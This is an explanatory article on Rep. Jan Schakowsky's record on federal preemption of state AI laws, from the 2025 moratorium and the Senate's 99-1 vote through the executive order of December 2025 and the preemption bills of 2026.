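# Jan Schakowsky and federal preemption of state AI laws after the Senate's 99-1 vote

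## What did the Senate remove in July 2025, and how did Schakowsky respond?

Jan Schakowsky is a Democratic US representative from Illinois. She won the state's 9th District, on Chicago's North Side and in nearby suburbs, in 1998 after eight years in the Illinois General Assembly, CBS News reported. She is the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee for Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which deals with consumer protection. On May 5, 2025, she announced that she would not run again in 2026 (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Latest News*, 2025). Her office's *Latest News* (2026) still listed her as ranking member in September 2026.

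Most of her work there has little to do with AI. In the month before the events below, she welcomed the House's 409-15 vote for the TICKET Act, a bill on event ticket pricing. She also led a letter against folding the Consumer Product Safety Commission into a larger department, and reintroduced a bill to make online platforms more accountable to their users. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, thanked her that May for their joint work on ticket sales and on crash tests that better protect women. The official hearing record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), includes his remarks.

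AI came before the subcommittee that spring in a budget bill. House Republicans had added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the ban. Schakowsky, a House member, had no vote on that amendment. She had opposed the ban earlier, in a committee vote, a press statement and a few minutes at a hearing.

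### How the moratorium worked

Preemption is the rule, based on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, that a valid federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress often preempts state laws by writing a national standard and specifying which state rules it displaces. The 2025 proposal, known as the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed number of years without setting a national standard to replace them. Supporters said this would end a "patchwork" of differing state laws that a company must follow at the same time, and would give Congress time to write one national rulebook.

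For ten years from enactment, no state, city or county could have enforced a law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The sentence quoted in *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) covers only enforcement, although the article describes the measure as a ban on passing such laws as well. A legislature could still have passed an AI law and waited until 2035 to enforce it.

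The House text exempted state laws that helped companies adopt AI, for example by speeding up licenses or permits. A "rule of construction" also limited the ban to rules that treat AI systems differently from other technical systems, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. On that reading, states could still have used an ordinary fraud statute against a fraudster who used AI, but not a statute written specifically for AI. Shortly before the House passed the bill, its Rules Committee also exempted any law that "carries a criminal penalty", according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

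That still left a lot of state law exposed. Treon's *House Republicans Push 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* cited a California law, due to take effect in 2026, that required generative AI developers to publish documentation of their training data. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* pointed to California's draft rules on automated decisions and to a possible effect on the landmark biometrics law in Illinois, Schakowsky's state.

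Republicans chose budget reconciliation because the Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, however, everything in such a bill must directly affect federal spending or revenue, and a bare ban on enforcing state laws does not obviously do so. Privacy Daily reported in *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement* (2025) that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, raised this problem the day after the text came out and added that blanket preemption was probably unconstitutional. The House drafters had put the ban in a section that funded commercial AI for federal computer systems.

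Senate Republicans' text of June 5 kept the moratorium at ten years but tied it more firmly to money, making it a condition for receiving funds from BEAD, the federal program of about $42 billion that pays states to extend broadband. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, compared the two versions in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* and warned that the condition could affect whether states took part in the program at all. On paper, a state could now keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the broadband money. The change seems to have satisfied the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule and by June 23 had let the ban go forward on a simple majority. The Consumer Federation of America protested the decision in *CFA Statement on Dangerous Decision by Senate Parliamentarian to Allow Moratorium* (2025).

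### What Schakowsky said in May

Schakowsky responded to the House text on May 12, the day after Republicans released it. She called the ban a "giant gift to Big Tech" and said that "Republicans care more about profits than people." She argued that it would let AI companies ignore consumer privacy protections, let deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio and video) spread, and let companies profile and deceive consumers. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, responded that afternoon by accusing Democrats of a "fear campaign". Schakowsky's words come from press reports, and according to PYMNTS her statement went to the *Washington Post*. Her office's *Latest News* (2025) does not list it among her releases from those weeks.

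Of her three charges, the one about profiling fits the House text best, since the ban explicitly named automated decision systems. Her charge about deepfakes was accurate when she made it, because dozens of states had laws aimed specifically at AI-made fakes, and the rule of construction did not protect laws of that kind. The later exemption for criminal penalties would have preserved some of them. Her charge about privacy went further than the text did. MultiState expected most privacy protections to stay in force and the ban to affect biometrics laws and rules about automated decisions.

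Two days later she voted against the moratorium. The Energy and Commerce Committee advanced it 29 to 24 early on May 14, after Democrats had tried to remove it, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Radical Compliance's *GOP Moves Ban on State AI Laws* counts all 29 Republicans in favor and all 24 Democrats against. Schakowsky is one of the committee's 24 Democratic members, so that count includes her vote. Her statement on the committee's action that day, the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Representative Schakowsky Condemns Committee Passage of Republican Reconciliation Bill* (2025), is about Medicaid, Planned Parenthood and tax cuts for the wealthy, and doesn't mention AI. The moratorium was a small part of a bill that she and most Democrats opposed for much larger reasons.

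Her fullest remarks came on May 21, when her subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. Her opening statement exists in two versions, and she asks for different things in each. In the prepared text, a few sentences titled *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*, Schakowsky (2025) called the ban "a big handout to Big Tech" and credited state laws with protecting privacy and data and helping to stop scams. She added that Congress "should be passing comprehensive federal legislation to protect consumers."

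Her spoken remarks were looser and angrier than her prepared text, and they left out its call for a federal law. She told the room she was "always, always thinking about" protecting consumers, and called ten years in which scams could flourish "just insane" and "reckless". She said the moratorium should last "zero time--zero time--as we watch AI develop, not 10 years". In context, she was rejecting this moratorium, not asking for a pause in AI development or stating a view on preemption in general. The prepared text is the better guide to what she wanted from Congress, though it doesn't specify whether the comprehensive federal law she called for would override the state laws she had praised.

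She also said of the ten-year ban, "We haven't done that for anything else." But Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who defended the moratorium in the Senate, compared it to the moratorium on internet taxes that Congress enacted in 1998. The comparison is only partly apt, because the 1998 law kept states from taxing a new kind of commerce, while the 2025 text would have kept them from enforcing rules that protect people from a product.

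Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the subcommittee, said of the ban, "No one wants this to be 10 years, right?", according to the transcript in *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). He would have liked it to last months, but said the long term was meant to send a message that everyone had to come to the table. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat speaking in time Schakowsky had yielded to her, made a concession that Schakowsky did not, agreeing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers alike. But Trahan thought a ban would give Congress one more reason not to act, and she pointed to the privacy bill that Republican leaders had dropped under industry pressure.

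Schakowsky said that the committee and the country had done "nothing, or very few things, to rein in Big Tech". She asked only one question, which was to Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She wanted to know which dangers to consumers most needed regulation, and Kak's answer ranged from scams to secret pricing algorithms. Schakowsky closed by saying that members of Congress ought to put consumers first, and that they should discuss "some smart regulation" if that was what it took. Bilirakis said he "couldn't agree more" and soon applied her phrase to the federal framework that Obernolte was drafting. Her wording committed her to so little on the shape of a federal law that a Republican chairman whose party had just voted for the moratorium could easily accept it.

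Schakowsky's harsher language also appeared in a statement that Kim Schrier of Washington read for the full committee's ranking member, Frank Pallone, which called the ban a "giant gift to Big Tech". In May 2025 Schakowsky was making the same case as the other committee Democrats, with her own emphasis on scams.

### The vote of July 1

The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it, and the Senate fight peaked at the end of June. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long worked on children's online safety, opposed the ban but then agreed with Cruz on a weaker version. It would have lasted five years, exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, and kept the tie to broadband money. Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours later, saying it could lead to greater harm, as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state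 AI law as compromise falls through* reports.

She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the whole provision, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also lists Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, as a sponsor and puts the vote at around 4:30 a.m., during an all-night session. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban.

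There are good reasons to doubt that the 99-1 vote reflected a consensus against preemption. Cruz had argued for the moratorium since May and had negotiated to save a version of it. Tillis was the lone dissenter, so Cruz too voted to strike it. The measure also had powerful supporters outside the Senate. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Brown and O'Brien, in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, as saying that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived."

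The likely vote count helps explain why the ban collapsed so quickly. Four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had opposed it publicly from the start of the Senate debate. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the ban, those four would bring the total to 51, a majority. When Blackburn backed a compromise, the count fell to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. This estimate relies on public positions, and other Republicans may have had private doubts. But it is consistent with a ban that looked safe while the deal held and lost once Blackburn left it. After that, senators who favored preemption had little to gain from defending a lost provision at dawn, so the 99-1 vote probably overstates the opposition considerably.

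The two lead sponsors did not reject federal rules either. Cantwell said the result would let senators "work together nationally" on a new federal framework for AI. Blackburn complained on the floor, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She objected to blocking state laws while Congress had no federal law to replace them, and a senator with that objection could still vote for preemption if it came with one.

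The amendment took the moratorium out of the bill, so states could keep enforcing their AI laws. It did not prevent a later Congress from overriding those laws, or settle whether a future federal AI statute should do so. By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering preemption again, as the Center for American Progress noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

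### Schakowsky's response

The Senate passed the rest of the package later on July 1, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a 50-50 tie. The House passed the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 votes to 214. Two Republicans joined all the Democrats in voting no, according to Shaw Local's *Illinois legislators react to House’s ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ passage* (2025), so Schakowsky was among those opposed. Her vote isn't evidence of her views on AI, because the Senate had removed the moratorium two days earlier.

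The Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Latest News* (2025) lists no release about the 99-1 vote, but the site also omits her May 12 statement against the ban, so the list may be incomplete. The closest evidence of her response is a joint letter to congressional leaders that she signed, dated November 26, 2025, nearly five months after the vote. It presented the July vote as a bipartisan message. The Office of Rep. Doris Matsui published the letter as *Matsui letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (2025), when the ban had returned in a new form.

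## What did she do when the ban returned through the defense bill and an executive order?

Schakowsky signed two joint letters opposing a Republican plan to put preemption into the annual defense bill. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the first, dated November 26, 2025, which also opposed an executive order that the White House was drafting. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, led the second, dated December 3. The defense bill plan failed, but President Trump signed the order on December 11.

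### The plan for the defense bill

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told Punchbowl News that party leaders were trying to revive the ban on enforcing state AI laws by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress treats as must-pass legislation each year. Negotiators hoped to finish the bill within days, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Scalise and David Sacks of the White House led the effort. *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), from Bloomberg Government, cited people familiar with the talks who said the aim was to head off new rules in New York and California.

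Trump backed the idea the next evening in a social media post, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warning that China would otherwise catch up. He wrote that Congress could put the standard in the NDAA or pass a separate bill.

Republican leaders had released no text, so people outside the talks couldn't tell whether they planned a national standard or another moratorium without one, or which state laws would survive.

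Critics objected to the choice of bill almost as much as to preemption itself. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan there was "really no argument to be made" that the measure had anything to do with defense. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it a "poison pill". Supporters had an answer, since Trump had presented the matter as a race with China. Congress also often adds unrelated measures to the defense bill, so the same complaint would apply to much else that it passes.

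A more practical worry was that members might not get a separate vote on the moratorium. In July, senators could vote on it by itself, and 99 voted against it. But leaders usually bring the final defense bill to the floor as a finished package, so a member who disliked one AI clause would probably have had to accept it or vote against the whole bill, including military pay.

The Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning House Democrats, surveyed its members and announced that a supermajority opposed adding any such language to the NDAA. The announcement called state laws consumers' only recourse against harm from AI, but federal consumer protection law already covers deceptive products. The caucus named no members and published no tally, so the announcement can't count as part of Schakowsky's own record.

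### The Matsui letter

Schakowsky was one of 81 House Democrats, seven of them from Illinois, who signed the letter that Rep. Matsui's office published. Her name is on the sixth page. Her signature is good evidence that she opposed both the NDAA plan and the draft order, but weaker evidence of which arguments mattered most to her, because she added no words of her own.

The signers argued that states should serve as "laboratories of democracy", trying out rules close to the people whom AI harms. Their main examples were Utah, a Republican state, and California, a Democratic one. In 2024, Utah required companies to disclose their use of generative AI, and a year later it added rules for mental health chatbots. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which set transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI developers. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI and Meta commented on it favorably.

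Those examples show that a state can act quickly and that large developers can operate under some state rules. They don't address the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, whose combined burden falls hardest on small companies. The signers came closest to addressing it when they praised SB 53 for its potential to align with a later federal framework.

The Matsui letter also argued that Congress had put nothing in place to take over from the states. The signers wrote that the federal government had yet to enact or "even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability. They cited reports of chatbots encouraging suicides, including that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and said that telling states not to act in these circumstances would be "especially irresponsible".

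Like Blackburn's objection in July, this one leaves room for preemption once Congress has written adequate federal protections. Lori Trahan, who had conceded in May that a patchwork of state laws was a problem, also signed. The signers said they were ready to work on "robust federal legislation", but did not say whether states could go further than such a law.

The signers also objected to using broadband money as pressure. They said tying BEAD funds to a state's AI laws would punish communities for wanting safeguards and delay essential projects. By their own description, the draft order targeted other discretionary grants and BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build its networks. A state could lose much of that money and still build its networks, so the warning about delays better fits a condition on construction money.

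As evidence of public support, the signers cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. That figure does little to settle the dispute over preemption, because people who want government rules don't necessarily prefer state rules to federal ones. The signers' list of opponents of the earlier moratorium is more relevant, since it included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

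### The Ross letter

On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The letter that the Office of Rep. Ross (2025) published is dated December 3. By then its main concern, preemption through the defense bill, had largely passed, but the signers also opposed putting a moratorium in "another unrelated legislative vehicle", an objection that applied to the alternatives Republicans were seeking.

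Only nine members signed this letter, all of them women, and Schakowsky's name comes last. It went to Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. The signers focused on harm to women and girls. They wrote that abusers use generative AI to stalk women and to make sexual images of them without consent. They also warned that survivors of domestic violence may ask a chatbot for legal or housing help, mistakenly believing that the conversation is private.

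The letter's signers wrote that about 95 percent of deepfakes are pornographic images made without consent, and that 99 percent of those depict women and girls. They attributed these numbers to "informed estimates" and named no study. They counted 44 states with laws protecting everyone from deepfakes and two more with laws protecting only minors. They also cited a North Dakota law from that April against using AI-powered robots to stalk or harass people.

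The Ross letter argued against preemption by citing specific harms, including the deepfakes Schakowsky had warned about in May. Two of its claims need qualifying. The signers wrote that a federal moratorium would strip women and girls of existing protections, but the House's spring version would have spared some deepfake laws, and nobody had published a text for the NDAA version. They also wrote that Congress had failed to pass legislation to meet the challenge, but that spring Congress had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. That law covers one of the harms in the letter and leaves the others to the states.

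Congress passed the defense bill without preemption. It is hard to credit the letters for this, since Scalise had backed away before Ross sent hers, and Republican governors and state officials were objecting too. But leaders need some Democratic votes to get a defense bill through the Senate, so public Democratic opposition probably made the provision harder to keep.

### How the executive order worked

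Trump announced on December 8 that he would act without Congress. "There must be only One Rulebook", he wrote in a post that LexisNexis' *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025) quotes. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14365, a written instruction to federal agencies. The Federal Register published the full text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order closely followed the draft that Matsui and her cosigners had described.

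Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify which ones the task force should challenge. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

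Within the same 90 days, the department had to issue a notice making states with laws on that list ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allowed. Trump also told other agencies to review their discretionary grants and consider limiting them to states that had no conflicting AI law, or that signed a binding promise not to enforce one during the grant period.

The executive order also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It directed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides a state law. The theory is that a state law that makes a model change a truthful answer forces the company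 to deceive its customers.

Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would not affect state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposed bill. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025), from the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that Trump had not explicitly promised to keep the task force or the agencies away from child safety laws.

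The administration argued in the order mainly that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and put the United States at a disadvantage in competing with foreign adversaries. Trump also objected that some states were regulating business beyond their borders and that others were pushing "ideological bias" into models. His example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force a model to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

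Critics from both parties replied that a president can't override state law by executive order. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote that an executive order could not preempt states, though "Congress could, theoretically, preempt states through legislation" (Miller, *Illinois legislator vows that state 'won't be bullied' by Trump executive order*, 2025). Sacks had argued that the federal government could act because it has power over interstate commerce. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge answered that states regulate interstate commerce all the time, and pointed to a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California set rules for pork even though they affected farmers elsewhere.

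The critics were right that the order had no direct effect on state law. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) wrote in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* that it "does not itself preempt state laws". But its operative sections don't depend on the power to preempt state laws. Trump told officials to sue, to withhold money and to look for preemption in existing federal law. A state law would stay in force until a court blocked it, Congress overrode it or the state gave it up. A state could give up its law without any ruling on whether the administration's legal theories were sound.

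Schakowsky appears to have issued no statement after the signing, though several colleagues did. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said the order was "not lawful" and that Trump should work with Congress on a federal standard (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan*, 2025). Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who had signed both letters with Schakowsky, called the order unconstitutional (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration's Unconstitutional Executive Order*, 2025). Schakowsky's position on the order therefore has to be inferred from the Matsui letter, which she signed 15 days before Trump acted and which opposed the main measures he adopted.

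### What was at stake in Illinois

Schakowsky's state, Illinois, had at least half a dozen AI laws when Trump signed the order, according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois leaders 'won't back down' following Trump's order limiting AI regulation*. The laws covered mental health care, hiring, education and the use of people's digital likenesses.

The mental health law shows the difference between the moratorium and the order. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The act bans the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and support work.

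Under the House moratorium, Illinois could have passed this law but almost certainly could not have enforced it until 2035. The act singles out AI, so the protection for rules that treat all technologies alike would not have applied. The exemption for criminal penalties would not have applied either, because the act relies on civil fines. The state might have used its ordinary licensing rules against a company selling chatbot therapy, if a court agreed that running a chatbot counts as practicing without a license.

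The order left the therapy act fully enforceable, but the Commerce Department could list the act, the task force could sue, or Illinois could lose grant money. The act is not an obvious target, since it bans a use of AI and doesn't require a model to alter truthful answers. An Illinois ban on discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, due to take effect on January 1, 2026, looked like a likelier target because it resembles the Colorado law that Trump had attacked by name.

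Pritzker's office called the order "unlawful" and "a blatant federal overreach", the Illinois Times reported. State Representative Dan Didech, a Democrat who has sponsored AI bills, told Miller that "many aspects of AI regulation should be addressed at the federal level", but said that withholding money guaranteed by statute was an unlawful way to punish states.

### What the order had led to by December 2026

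Colorado conceded the most. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department went to court over the state's 2024 AI Act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement centered on consumer notices. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

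It is hard to say how much of this retreat was due to the order. In June, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* described a wider move among state lawmakers away from broad laws on AI bias, after governors had judged earlier attempts too hard on the industry. AP also reported that the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state or withheld money. Broadband Breakfast's later account is more specific about the lawsuit and probably the better guide to it, and it reports no state losing funds.

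The FTC's chairman was due to issue a policy statement by about March 11, 2026, but the commission did not vote until July 1, when it agreed 2-0 to seek comment on a proposed one. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal, and Broadband Breakfast included no federal statute among the year's main attempts at preemption.

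Meanwhile, AP reported that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the sponsors were Republicans. In Illinois, a bill on the most advanced AI models passed almost unanimously and was on Pritzker's desk by mid-June. It would require developers to have plans for preventing catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow those plans. California and New York already required such plans, but not the audits. The bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, wasn't worried about Trump's threat and described Illinois as "pretty independent."

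By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the fiscal 2027 defense bill (NDAA), according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). By early December, no leader had publicly campaigned to add AI preemption to the bill, as Scalise had a year before, although a provision could still appear in the final negotiations. Supporters had turned to separate bills. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one of these, a bipartisan House draft that would preempt some state laws for three years.

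## Does she oppose every federal law that overrides state law?

No. In 2022 Schakowsky cosponsored a privacy bill that would have overridden many state laws, including much of California's. The later bills she opposed would also have limited the states, but she thought most of them protected people too little. Her votes alone don't show whether she objected more to the limits on states or to the weak protections.

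Much of the argument depends on whether a federal law sets a floor, which is a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. A floor leaves stronger state laws in force, so a company still has to check what each state requires. Only a ceiling gives companies a single set of rules, but it also stops states from dealing with problems that Congress missed.

### The privacy bill she cosponsored in 2022

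Frank Pallone introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in June 2022, when Democrats controlled the House and Schakowsky chaired the consumer protection subcommittee. She was one of three original cosponsors, with Bilirakis and another Republican, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington. The bill would have limited the personal data that companies could collect and, after a delay, let people sue over some violations. Schakowsky voted for it that July, when the full committee approved it 53 to 2. Both no votes came from California Democrats.

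In exchange, the bill would have overridden state laws on the matters it covered, with exceptions that included general consumer protection and civil rights laws. It also exempted two Illinois statutes by name. The Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and the Genetic Information Privacy Act restricts the use of genetic test results. California would have kept its right to sue over data breaches but lost most of its broader privacy law.

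The House never voted on the bill. At the May 2025 hearing, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record, Bilirakis reminded Democrats that their own leaders had blocked it after it passed the committee.

Schakowsky's support for this bill is the best evidence that she doesn't oppose all preemption. It is weaker evidence that she would accept a federal ceiling that weakened Illinois's protections, because the bill preserved the two privacy laws that Illinois had the most reason to defend.

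### The child-safety bills

On December 2, 2025, her subcommittee held a hearing on 19 bills about children's safety online, including a few on AI chatbots. Schakowsky (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, wrote that Congress "must pass a comprehensive privacy bill to protect all Americans." Until then, she continued, "blocking states from protecting kids is a shameless handout to corporations and billionaires."

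She doesn't seem to have delivered that line. In the transcript published in *House Hearing on Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online* (Hendrix, 2025), she stumbled over a remark about states being unable to "do their own bill" and then yielded to Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat. The "handout" line therefore comes from a written text. It is still the clearest condition she has put on her opposition, because "until then" implies that a comprehensive privacy law could change her answer.

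Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued for a ceiling at the hearing. He said the internet "is not partitioned by state lines" and that a patchwork of state rules confuses platforms and consumers. He wanted a strong, preemptive federal law so that every American child would have the same high level of protection. But a floor would also protect children in states that have passed nothing, so only the confusion he described is a reason for a ceiling.

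Bilirakis worried instead that courts would strike the laws down. Judges had already found that some well-meant state laws violated the First Amendment, and he said he had revised his own Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) to survive such a challenge. That risk is a good reason to draft a federal bill carefully, but it doesn't explain why the bill should also displace state laws that courts have upheld.

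The subcommittee voted on 18 bills on December 11, the day Trump signed his executive order. This time Schakowsky did mention the states. She said she was "furious" and called the bills "terribly inadequate". She also told her colleagues that "we do have to allow states to participate", according to Hendrix (2025), in *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. She objected both to weak rules and to shutting out the states, and did not say which mattered more.

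Pallone said the "broad preemption language" in KOSA and in COPPA 2.0, an update of the federal children's privacy law, would override state laws on data privacy and product liability. Bereaved parents could then lose the ability to sue. He called this a ceiling on children's safety. Lori Trahan said that combining weak standards with a low federal ceiling was the worst of all worlds. Both bills advanced on party-line votes, so Schakowsky almost certainly voted against them.

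The full committee took up nine bills on March 5, 2026. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* for that session, Schakowsky (2026) urged members to oppose them as "still weak" and wrote that she was waiting for "the real bill". She didn't mention preemption or the states, so the statement is evidence that she wanted tougher duties on platforms, but not that she opposed overriding state law.

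### Self-driving cars

The SELF DRIVE Act raised a similar choice for a physical product, the self-driving car. Under a January 2026 draft, a manufacturer would write and certify its own "safety case" for an automated driving system, then file it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. According to a lawyer's analysis reported by Smart Cities Dive (2026), states and cities could then no longer regulate vehicles with that system, although they might keep some rules for vehicles already in use.

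A state would therefore lose much of its authority once a company filed a document it had certified itself. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected at a January hearing that the draft did not require companies to submit safety cases routinely. The industry answered that driverless cars should reduce crashes and that national standards would get them on the road sooner.

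The subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) lists Schakowsky among the Democrats who voted no. The vote count supports this, since the subcommittee's May 2025 roster has exactly 11 Democrats, including Pallone. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write the bill, withdrew her sponsorship and also voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

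Schakowsky voted against a bill that would have preempted state law, but she left no explanation tying her vote to preemption. Smart Cities Dive attributed the no votes to concerns about preemption and about how little data companies would have to report. Her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026) for February 10 covers neither concern. She wrote that almost 40,000 people die on American roads each year, that NHTSA needed more resources, and that Congress "must start pairing innovation with safety".

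The bill went on to the full committee. Guthrie agreed that it needed more time and said he was trying to meet the September 30 deadline for a larger transportation bill.

### The privacy bill of 2026

Schakowsky opposed a comprehensive federal privacy bill at a June 3, 2026 hearing that did not include a vote. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Schakowsky (2026) called it an "extremist bill" that "puts corporations over consumers". She objected that it would block stronger state privacy laws and prevent consumers from suing Big Tech. She also complained that Republicans had left Democrats out of the drafting after years of bipartisan work on privacy.

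This statement qualifies her December one, because it shows that she won't accept just any comprehensive privacy law. She cosponsored the 2022 bill even though it too would have blocked some stronger state laws, as Californians complained at the time. That bill let people sue, left the Illinois statutes in place and had Democratic authors. By her account, the 2026 bill took away the right to sue and had no Democratic input.

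The right to sue is probably the most revealing of these differences. A private lawsuit may be the only way to enforce a law when the regulator is slow or short of staff, and Illinois's biometrics act is enforced largely through such suits. The simplest reading of the two bills is that Schakowsky will accept overriding state laws in exchange for federal rights that people can enforce themselves. Partisan trust may also explain some of the change, and three sentences of objections are too few to show how much each motive mattered.

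### The Great American AI Act

Bills aimed directly at AI came after the White House changed its approach. In March 2026 it published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes it. AP reported that the administration also wanted federal laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The framework had no legal force, but it moved the effort from executive orders to Congress.

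Marsha Blackburn, who helped kill the moratorium in July 2025, later released her own draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would also preempt conflicting state laws.

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the House draft on June 4. Trahan's involvement was notable because she had spoken against the moratorium in May 2025, in time Schakowsky gave her, and had attacked the "federal ceiling" in KOSA that December. Section 121 of their Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), it would preserve state laws that apply to everyone and the right to sue under common law. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI.

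Under the draft, a state could still restrict a chatbot that poses as a therapist, because that is a use of AI. But it could not require a company to publish a summary of its model's training data, as California does, because that concerns the model's development. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would preempt this California law and part of another on watermarking AI-made content. The office said the draft would "federalize" the safety rules for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish between "federalizing" a state law and preempting it.

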